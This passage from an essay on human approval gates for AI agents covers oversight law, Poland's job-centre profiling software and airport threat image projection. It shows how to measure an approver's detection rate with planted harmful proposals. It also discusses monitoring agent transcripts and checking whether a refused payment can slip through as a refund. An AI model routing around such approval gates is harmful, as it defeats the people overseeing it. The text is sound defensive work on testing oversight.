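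One reply is that people do more than catch errors. Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that a person may be there to give reasons, treat the people affected with dignity or take responsibility. An Uber driver may value talking to someone who can restore his account, even if such conversations don't make Uber's decisions more accurate on average. This is a good reason to keep a person involved in some decisions, but it doesn't justify telling the public that she makes a faulty system safe. *Humans in the Loop* also criticises laws that add a person without deciding what that person's role is.

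Another reply is that the evidence is less bleak than Green suggests, since the Allegheny County hotline staff and the volunteers with better displays show that people can oversee software under some conditions. These cases still support Green's burden of proof more than they undermine it, because nobody can tell without checking whether a particular office meets those conditions.

Laux, in an earlier paper on the AI Act, accepts much of the criticism but proposes institutional remedies. He assumes that overseers may be incompetent or have bad motives, and recommends checks on them such as limited terms, collective decisions and duties to give reasons. These would help most against carelessness and conflicts of interest, and less when a conscientious approver can't see the error.

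Green's own proposal also has a drawback, because proof and public approval take time, and people are harmed in the meantime if officials decide worse without the algorithm. A lighter version that requires evidence in proportion to the stakes might suit a private company. For example, the company would have to test the approver before letting the system block someone's income, but not before letting it send a reminder about a missing invoice number.

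None of the rules in the table below sets a minimum review time or a minimum share of wrong decisions the reviewer must catch. A company could formally comply with most of them and still have the tired approver from the earlier examples, who stops 5% of harmful proposals.

| Rule | Authority | Competence | Information | Time | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22, as regulators and the Amsterdam court apply it | Can change the decision | Able to judge the case | Facts beyond the software's output | No minimum | Company must show that the review was real |
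| UK, Article 22A, with the ICO's test | Can alter the decision before it applies | Required | Not listed in the Act | No minimum | "Real influence", but no set measure |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Can override or stop the system | Training and competence | The system's limits and how to read its output | No minimum | No set detection rate for overseers |
| California, health insurance | Only a clinician may deny care as unnecessary | Licensed and competent in the clinical issues | Patient's history, circumstances and doctor's recommendation | Deadlines, but no minimum | Periodic review of the AI tool, not the clinician |
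| Pentagon Directive 3000.09 | "Appropriate" judgment over the use of force | Trained operators | Understandable controls and system status | No minimum | Realistic tests of the weapon, but no set detection rate for operators |

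## Testing whether a gate catches errors

The law doesn't set a detection rate, so a company has to measure for itself what share of harmful proposals its approver stops. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), defines effective oversight as human involvement that improves outcomes, for example by preventing harm. An ordinary approval log can't show whether an approver meets that standard, because it records only their decisions.

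### What a refusal rate can and can't show

Suppose the accounts-payable approver refuses 3% of proposals, or 30 in every 1,000, and one of the 1,000 is harmful. Her log fits two very different people:

| Per 1,000 proposals | Catches everything | Catches nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful proposals refused | 1 | 0 |
| Harmless proposals refused | 29 | 30 |
| False refusal rate | 2.90% | 3.00% |
| Refusal rate | 3% | 3% |

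Each of them refuses 2,250 proposals a year, but the first prevents about $150,000 of losses and the second prevents none.

A very low refusal rate is more informative, because an approver can't stop more harmful proposals than she refuses:

detection rate ≤ refusal rate ÷ base rate

If she refuses only one proposal in 5,000, she stops at most 20% of the harmful ones. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) similarly argues that someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate isn't reviewing it. That is a fair conclusion after a few months without a refusal, but not after a day, because on about 74% of days the agent makes no harmful proposal and she is right to refuse nothing.

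#### Few overrides in Poland's job centres

In 2014, Polish job centres began using software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. About a third landed in the profile that offered almost no help. Counsellors could change the result but did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to ministry figures cited in Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology*.

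Counsellors may have deferred to the software. To change a profile, they had to type a justification, and they saw an on-screen warning that the system recorded every change. Interviews averaged 5.2 minutes in December 2014. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that staff lacked time and feared repercussions if someone later questioned a decision, and EDPS adds that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. If 5% of the profiles were wrong, for example, counsellors corrected at most 12% of the mistakes with the override.

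The other reading is that counsellors influenced the result before the software calculated it. They chose how to ask the questions and which standard answers to enter. The form had no option for homelessness, for example, so one counsellor sometimes ticked "too much competition" as the reason a homeless person couldn't find work. *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) found that staff were critical of the algorithm but worked around it without openly correcting it, so the 0.58% figure doesn't include these workarounds.

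Both readings are probably true of different offices, since 49.3% of counsellors had changed a profile at least once. Neither shows that people got the right help, because a counsellor who adjusts the answers may correct a mistake or add one, and the unemployed person couldn't see which answers the counsellor had ticked. Someone could have tested this by sending counsellors fictional clients whose correct profiles were known and comparing those with the final profiles, however the counsellors reached them.

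The government decided to scrap the system by December 2019. Auditors had found it ineffective, and the Constitutional Court had ruled against it because parliament hadn't set out what data it could use.

### How airports test their screeners

Airports have used planted tests for years because real bombs are rare. In *threat image projection*, software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. Many countries require this system. A screener's hit rate is the share of these images she detects. At many European airports, screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

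Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, report an average hit rate of 88% at one European airport, and about 80% to 90% in earlier studies. They also asked 51 screeners to judge 600 of the airport's test images. After correction for how the researchers had picked the images, 34% looked unrealistic, with 65% for loose items in a tray and 8% for bags. In some, the threat seemed to pass through another object. In others, it was somewhere no terrorist would hide it (for example, a gun on top of a small purse).

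Unrealistic threats are probably easier to spot, so the 88% hit rate likely overstates how well screeners would detect real threats. But even if they caught every image that looked unrealistic, their hit rate on the rest would be about 82%. Screeners with higher hit rates also do better in a separate certification test. The method therefore seems reliable for comparing screeners, but less reliable for estimating how many real bombs they would miss.

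### Running a seeded test

In accounts payable, a seeded test could work like this:

1. Choose harms that the gate is supposed to stop, starting with frauds and mistakes that have actually happened. Include some that would benefit the company, such as underpaying a supplier. In an experiment with 1,400 professionals that EDPS describes, people who made hiring and lending decisions tended to put their company's interests above fairness.
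2. Create the whole trail of evidence. If the test is a changed bank account, the approver should find the fraudster's email, a plausible invoice and the old account number when she looks for them.
3. Plant the tests at random times across the whole shift and keep them rare, for example one a day.
4. Make it impossible for a test payment to go out. The payment system should reject every test's reference number, and as a second safeguard the account number should be one that no bank will accept. The approver's screen must not show that the proposal is a test.
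5. Record her answer, how long she took and which documents she opened. If she puts the payment on hold to investigate, count it as caught. If the request expires unanswered, don't.
6. Tell her as soon as she answers that it was a test, so that she doesn't phone a real supplier about a fake invoice. If she missed it, show her the evidence and ask what she looked at.

The fourth step needs the most care. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a test becomes an incident if it changes the live system. It also recommends checking whether a refusal blocks every path to the action and whether a modified action needs new approval. The company can check both in a copy of the payment system. For the first check, a tester refuses a payment and then tries to send the same money as a refund. For the second, the tester changes the account number on a payment that someone has already approved.

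Tests planted only in the approver's queue miss harmful actions that never reach her. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) therefore proposes planting flaws across all of an AI agent's activity and measuring the share that neither the monitoring software nor a person catches. It estimates that agents produce 50 to 100 million transcripts a week and that people read about 50 of them, so a perfect score from those readers would mean very little by itself. The paper compares its proposal with the testing of medical laboratories, which must analyse samples whose results are known but withheld from them, alongside samples from real patients.

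### How many tests are enough

A detection rate measured in tests is only an estimate. If the number of tests is fairly large, the usual 95% interval is:

rate ± 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate) ÷ number of tests)

In Anthropic's study of permission prompts, 143 of 1,053 testers stopped the dangerous command, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 11.5% to 15.7%. A finance office will have far fewer tests, so its interval will be wider. If its approver stops 27 of 60, her detection rate is 45%, but the interval runs from 32% to 58%. The rested approver's gate breaks even at 34%, which falls inside that interval, so the company still can't tell whether the gate is worth having. If she stops 45 of 100, the interval is 35% to 55%, which lies just above the break-even rate, so the company can conclude that the gate is worth having.

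The formula doesn't work for a perfect score, because it gives an interval with no width. If her true miss rate is *m*, the chance that she stops all *n* tests is (1 − m)ⁿ. For 20 tests, that chance falls to 5% when *m* is about 14%, so if she stops all 20, her miss rate could still be as high as 14%. To show with 95% confidence that it is below 5%, she would have to stop 59 in a row. To show that it is below 1%, she would need 299.

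It takes fewer tests to show that a gate is very bad. The tired approver refuses fewer harmless proposals, so her gate would need a detection rate of only about 21% to break even. If she misses all 13 errors in a batch of tests, the company can be 95% confident that her detection rate is below that.

These calculations assume that the tests are independent and resemble the harms the company cares about. Testing a gate with twenty versions of the same changed account doesn't show whether it would catch duplicate invoices.

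#### Detecting more by refusing more

An approver can also raise her detection rate by flagging more items, without getting better at recognising fraud. In a mathematical model from *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026), reviewers' detection rate rises from 21.5% to 50.6% solely because they accept false alarms on 20% of harmless items instead of 5%.

Signal detection theory separates the two with a measure of how well a person tells harmful from harmless:

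d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false refusal rate)

Here z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. The rested approver, who stops 45% of harmful proposals and 8.3% of harmless ones, has a d′ of about 1.26. Suppose her manager warns her and she then stops 60% of harmful proposals and 16% of harmless ones. Her d′ is now 1.25, so she is refusing more proposals but is no better at spotting fraud. At the costs used earlier, the change loses the company about 8 cents per proposal.

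### What other measures can hide

Seeded tests are slow to accumulate, so a company will want other evidence too.

Response times are easy to collect, and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests comparing the median with the time available. An impossibly short time proves that nobody read the proposal, but a long one may only mean that the approver was away from her desk. A median of 16 seconds can also hide hundreds of one-second approvals. It is more useful to check whether she spends longer on changed accounts than on ordinary invoices, and how long she spent on the tests she missed. If she approved a planted fraud in two seconds, she probably didn't look at it, whereas if she took a minute, she may have checked the wrong thing.

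A decline in the detection rate over a session suggests fatigue, but the afternoon's proposals may differ from the morning's. Planting tests at random times largely solves this problem, but the company needs many tests. Distinguishing a 17% detection rate early in the day from a 5% rate later would require about 105 tests in each period, which would take most of a year at one test a day. A refusal rate that falls during the day is a poor substitute for planted tests because the unusual invoices may arrive in the morning.

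Audits of approved payments can find harm that nobody thought to plant. But if the rested approver misses 55% of harmful proposals, only about one in 1,670 of her approvals is harmful, so an auditor who checks 500 at random has a 74% chance of finding none, even if he recognises every fraud he sees. If he instead checks 500 approved payments to newly changed accounts, where one proposal in 50 is fraudulent, he can expect to find about six. He also needs evidence the approver didn't have. If he only rereads the screen she saw, he is reviewing outputs alone, and Mitchell and colleagues cite research showing that this doesn't reliably catch AI systems' errors.

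Near misses are harmful payments that the reviewer approved but something else stopped, such as the bank rejecting the account. Each one should count as a failure of the gate, even though the company lost nothing. The number recorded depends heavily on whether staff report them. If it drops after a manager reprimands someone for a near miss, staff may just have stopped reporting them.

### Comparing the software, the person and both together

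If a gate includes an automatic reviewer, it may stop most harm because of the software rather than the human approvers. A company can find out by giving the same mix of harmful and harmless proposals to the software alone, to approvers who can't see its verdict, and to approvers who can. It should assign approvers to the two groups at random and compare the total loss from missed harm, false refusals and review time, rather than accuracy.

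Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (95% interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39). A study that compares only people with and without software would therefore usually make the combination look good, even when the software would have done better alone.

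The result depended strongly on who was better to begin with. When people outperformed the AI system, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI system was better, adding a person made the result worse by 0.54. Two tasks from the same group of experiments illustrate this:

| Share correct | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
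| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the machine. In over 95% of the systems they studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI system's input, much as an approver does. Human-AI combinations did worse when people chose between fixed options, as they do when approving or vetoing an action, than when they created something.

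Still, the average is a poor guide to any one gate, because results varied widely between experiments. The experiments also date from 2020 to mid-2023, and the analysis left out tasks that a person or an AI system couldn't do alone. An approver who phones the supplier brings in evidence that the software can't get, which might make the two together much better than either alone.

More recent results also suggest measuring each combination of people and software directly. In Anthropic's study, adding the testers' refusals to the software's would have stopped only 0.6 percentage points more of the dangerous commands. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work but 29.6% of the other's.

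The arm in which people work alone also shows whether the approver could cope if the automatic reviewer failed. In Gan and Gan's model, a company with a very good automatic checker detects 99.3% of errors while the checker works. But the company stops giving its staff routine practice, and they detect only 21.5% when the checker first fails. Staff with a less informative checker keep practising and detect 75.0% when it first fails. These numbers are illustrative, but Gan and Gan cite an observational study of colonoscopies with a similar result. After hospitals introduced AI assistance, the share of unassisted examinations in which doctors found precancerous growths fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, though a change in patients could explain part of the drop.

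The company should therefore repeat this arm regularly. US nuclear regulators similarly require reactor operators to pass an operating test every year.

### Objections to seeded tests

Some staff will see planted frauds as a trap, particularly if they learn about them only after failing one. The company can avoid most of the deception by telling approvers that it runs tests, what it records and who sees the results. Only the timing and content have to stay secret. It should also be slow to judge individuals. An approver with a true detection rate of 45% will stop two or fewer out of ten tests about 10% of the time. In a team of ten such approvers, there is a 65% chance that at least one will do that badly. Airports can hold individual screeners to a minimum detection rate because they can collect many more results for each one.

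Tests also make harmful proposals look more common than they are. With one test a day, the approver sees an average of 1.3 harmful proposals in 301, more than four times the real base rate. Because of the low-prevalence effect, she will probably catch a larger share of them than she would without the tests. Airports benefit from this, and it is one reason they use threat image projection. It becomes a problem if a company tests for a month, stops, and assumes the detection rate will stay the same. More frequent tests may also lead to more false refusals. Each percentage-point rise in the false-refusal rate costs about $3,750 a year, which is as much as a 2.5-point rise in the detection rate saves.

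The hardest objection to answer is that planted harms may not resemble real ones. A test designer can make the fraud too obvious, or leave a clue that it is a test, such as an invoice with no earlier correspondence. To check, the company could occasionally show approvers a mix of old tests and real frauds and ask them to pick out the tests. If they can do so reliably, the measured detection rate probably overstates how much real fraud they catch. Even realistic tests cover only the harms that someone has imagined, so the company should turn every real loss and near miss into a new test, and keep auditing the riskiest approvals for harms it hasn't thought of.

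### Repairing, replacing or removing a gate

The company should decide before it starts testing what results would make it change the gate. Otherwise it will be tempted to explain away a bad score. Its rules might look like this:

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| A refused payment can still go out, or an approved one can change | Repair: block those payments until someone has fixed the software |
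| The approver misses tests within a few seconds | Repair: send her fewer proposals or give her more time |
| She looks carefully but still misses them | Repair: show better evidence, or require a phone call |
| After repairs, her detection rate is still below break-even | Replace: use a fixed rule, a payment cap or an automatic reviewer |
| The software alone costs less in total than the two together | Replace: let the software decide that class of proposals |
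| Even a perfect approver would cost more than the harm she prevents | Remove the gate |

The last rule comes from the expected-loss test and needs no seeded tests. The others should rest on enough tests to rule out bad luck. If the tired approver stops 5 of 100 seeded errors, the confidence interval for her catch rate is roughly 2% to 11%. That is well below her break-even point of 21%, so the gate is currently losing money.

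Some gates have to stay even if they fail a test. If the law requires a person to make the decision, the company has to keep repairing the gate or stop using the agent for that work. If one mistake could ruin the company, it should limit what the agent can do before it removes the approver.

Removing a gate can also change the base rate, because a fraudster may notice that nobody checks small invoices any more. The company could begin by removing the gate for a random half of the proposals in one class and having someone audit both halves for a few months. If the added harm in the half without a gate exceeds what its review used to cost, the company should put the gate back.
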